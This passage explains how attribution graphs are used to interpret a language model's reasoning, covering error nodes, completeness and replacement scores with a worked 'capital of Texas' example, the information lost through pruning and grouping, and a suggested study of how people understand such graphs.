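5. Group similar units by hand and label them.

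Error nodes make the totals correct, but nobody knows what they represent. Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on them. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from words or labelled units instead of error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt without passing through an error node.

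If a chain runs from the prompt to "Texas" to "capital of Texas" to the answer "Austin", and errors supply 10% of the input at each of the three steps, the completeness score would be 90%. The replacement score would be only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, because the errors compound along the path. A long chain of reasoning can therefore have a good completeness score even though the graph explains much less of the full path from prompt to answer.

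Pruning loses more information, because many weak influences can matter together even if each is too small to keep. Grouping units also hides the differences between them. Other information is missing before pruning starts. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to "Dallas" and not to another word. The graph also shows only active units, so it would leave out a backup that would take over if the "Texas" unit failed.

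The scores only describe the calculation for the original prompt, so researchers have to change the original model to look for such a backup. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the path through the state is real, but it doesn't rule out other paths.

No published experiment appears to have studied the mental models that people form from attribution graphs. Korman and Khemlani found that people prefer connected chains, which gives some reason for concern because a well-pruned graph often looks like one. Researchers could show people the Dallas graph with and without its error nodes, and ask what the model would answer if someone switched off "Texas". The correct response is that they can't tell from the graph.
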